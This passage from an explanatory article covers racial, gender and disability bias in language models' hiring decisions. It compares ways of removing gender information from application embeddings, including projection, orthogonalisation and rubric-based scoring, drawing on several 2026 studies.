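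The studies also used models of different sizes, with 2 to 3 billion weights in one and 12 to 27 billion in the other. The smaller models seem to have been fragile in general, since adding a single sentence could make them accept or reject everyone.

Finally, the gap in acceptance rates can miss bias that Nguyen and Tan's score detects. Suppose changing the name turns 10 acceptances into rejections and 10 rejections into acceptances. The gap is zero, but Nguyen and Tan's score would count all 20 decisions that race changed. Some of this kind of bias may have survived Karvonen and Marks's edit without appearing in their results.

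### Bias in newer models

Racial bias in language models' hiring decisions has changed with newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models with more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. A 2023 OpenAI model favoured white applicants by 2.1 points, a 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.6 points, and a 2026 model showed no significant gap. The largest gap among models from 2024 or later was 3 points, in favour of Black applicants. Resetting a component to its midpoint doesn't require knowing which group the model favours, which is useful because the favoured group can change between versions.

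Projection requires knowing which attributes matter, because an edit fitted only to race and gender isn't designed to help disabled candidates. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that, across 29 models, female and Black candidates had an advantage while disabled candidates were at a disadvantage. It traces part of this to alignment training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to users. This training shifted the models' internal representation of disability towards lower odds of hiring, and those of race and gender towards higher odds.

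A small gap in decisions also doesn't show that a model ignores the attribute. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used a hiring task similar to Karvonen and Marks's and compared the models' decisions with a direction in their embeddings that represents expertise. It concludes that tests of behaviour often underestimate the distinctions a model makes internally. This is consistent with the earlier finding that models that seemed fair with a bare prompt became biased when the prompt described a company. But embedding tests can detect distinctions that never affect a decision.

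### Learning from biased decisions

In the hiring tests so far, the language model's weights stayed fixed, so it could not adapt to the edited embeddings. Many organisations instead train a new model on their own past decisions. If those decisions were unfair to women, the new model predicts them more accurately by using any trace of gender that the projection missed.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied this with 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct and then added a known bias, raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount. They used an OpenAI model to turn each applicant's CV, essays, letters and transcripts into an embedding of about 1,000 numbers,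 then trained a linear model to predict the biased scores from the embeddings.

Let p be the probability that an applicant is a man, given the embedding. On average, the added bias is b for a man and −b for a woman, so the best prediction of the biased score is

predicted true score + bp − b(1 − p) = predicted true score + b(2p − 1)

The model therefore reproduces the bias to the extent that the embedding reveals gender. To measure this, the researchers changed the names, pronouns and other signs of gender in each application. Changing an application from female to male raised p by 0.91 on average, so an added bias of b = 1 gives the male version an extra 1.8 points. At b = 2.5, almost none of the top-ranked 20 percent of applicants were women.

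The same formula applies after a projection. If the new model can still predict gender from the edited embeddings, p still varies between applicants and the bias returns. Linear guardedness prevents a linear model from learning this particular bias, because the bias depends only on gender, but a nonlinear model can still learn it. Removing the obvious signs of gender from the text before embedding it also leaves a good deal of information about gender. A classifier trained on the redacted applications could still tell men from women with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with almost 1 for the originals.

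Isley and colleagues tested a form of orthogonalisation that made every feature uncorrelated with gender. They report that "moderate" bias remained when they switched the signs of gender, and that the applicants it selected had lower true scores than those chosen by their own method.

Their explanation is that removing gender pushes decisions towards selecting men and women at equal rates, even if one group is better qualified. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for 40 places, and 30 of the women and 10 of the men are qualified. If the embeddings are completely independent of gender, any rule based on them will select 20 of each on average, so at least 10 places will go to unqualified men on average. A projection only equalises the group averages, so it has a weaker effect in the same direction. Isley and colleagues add that such balancing may be illegal in the United States.

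Another likely cause is that the average man and the average woman differ in more than names and pronouns. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for gendered wording and another for public service, and the average man differs from the average woman by (1, −1). Switching the wording of an application from female to male changes the embedding by (1, 0). Projecting out (1, −1) makes the group averages equal, but it turns that change into (0.5, 0.5), so a model that rewards public service will give the male version a higher score.

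Projecting out the average difference between the two versions of each application would remove this effect for a linear model. But, as with other counterfactual pairs, it would leave gender predictable, so the model could still learn the bias in the scores. The comparison doesn't include this option.

### Scoring applications against a rubric

Isley and colleagues instead built an embedding only from information that should count. They worked with the admissions officers to list 396 criteria, such as grades in particular subjects, years of work in different sectors and the strength of each recommendation. A language model then scored every application on each criterion, and these scores replaced the ordinary embedding.

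Gender was much harder to predict from the rubric scores, with an AUROC of 0.62. Models trained on the rubric scores showed almost no bias when the signs of gender changed, however large the bias in the training scores. They also selected higher-scoring and more gender-balanced classes than any other method tested.

The test somewhat favours the rubric, because the researchers revised the rubric when their early models' scores differed greatly from the officers', and then used the officers' scores as the ground truth. But the rubric also did better than ordinary embeddings when the ground truth was students' first-year grades in quantitative courses.

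A rubric takes a lot of work to build, and it can't correct a bias in how past decisions weighed legitimate criteria. In another test, the researchers added points for degrees in economics, business and engineering, which were more common among men. The rubric model still treated male and female versions of an application alike, but it learned to overvalue those degrees. Once the researchers added enough points, the applicants it selected had lower true scores than those selected with ordinary embeddings.
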